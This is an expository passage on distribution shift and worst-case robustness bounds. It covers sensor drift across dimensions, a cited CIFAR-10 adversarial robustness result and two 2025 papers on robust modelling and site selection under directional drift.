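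The size of the discrepancy depends partly on the number of dimensions. A single sensor can drift only up or down. If both are equally likely, the ageing sensor from the start of this section has a failure rate of 1% half the time and zero otherwise, so the worst case is twice the average. In d dimensions, a random direction has a typical component of 1/√d along any fixed line. With 100 sensors, a combined drift of length 0.1 in a random direction therefore typically moves the readings only about 0.01 towards or away from a given flat threshold. The order-infinity worst case is then about ten times too high even when the drift is towards the threshold.

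The difference is large for images, which have thousands of dimensions. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network fails on every image when attacked within 8/255, but the one Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested lost only 6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set.

Nobody knows the direction of drift in advance, and averaging over random directions is an assumption, often a poor one. Heat may push the readings of 100 sensors the same way, and if the failure threshold concerns their sum, the drift moves the sum directly towards the threshold. A worst-case bound holds for every direction, including any that nobody thought of. This seems a good reason to accept a pessimistic number for a failure that must almost never happen, but not for a forecast of how many support calls an ageing product will cause.

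When something is known about the direction of drift, it is better to use that knowledge than a ball that treats all directions alike. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) builds its set of distributions from the changes in inputs and relationships expected in the task.

*Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) simulates a researcher choosing sites for an experiment whose results will be applied to a population that has since drifted. Choosing sites by an order-1 worst case gave less bias and a smaller mean squared error than an existing method whenever there was any drift, but the existing method did better when there was none. The simulation also gave the robust method the correct value of the drift parameter, which a real researcher would have to estimate, perhaps from how far the population moved in earlier years.
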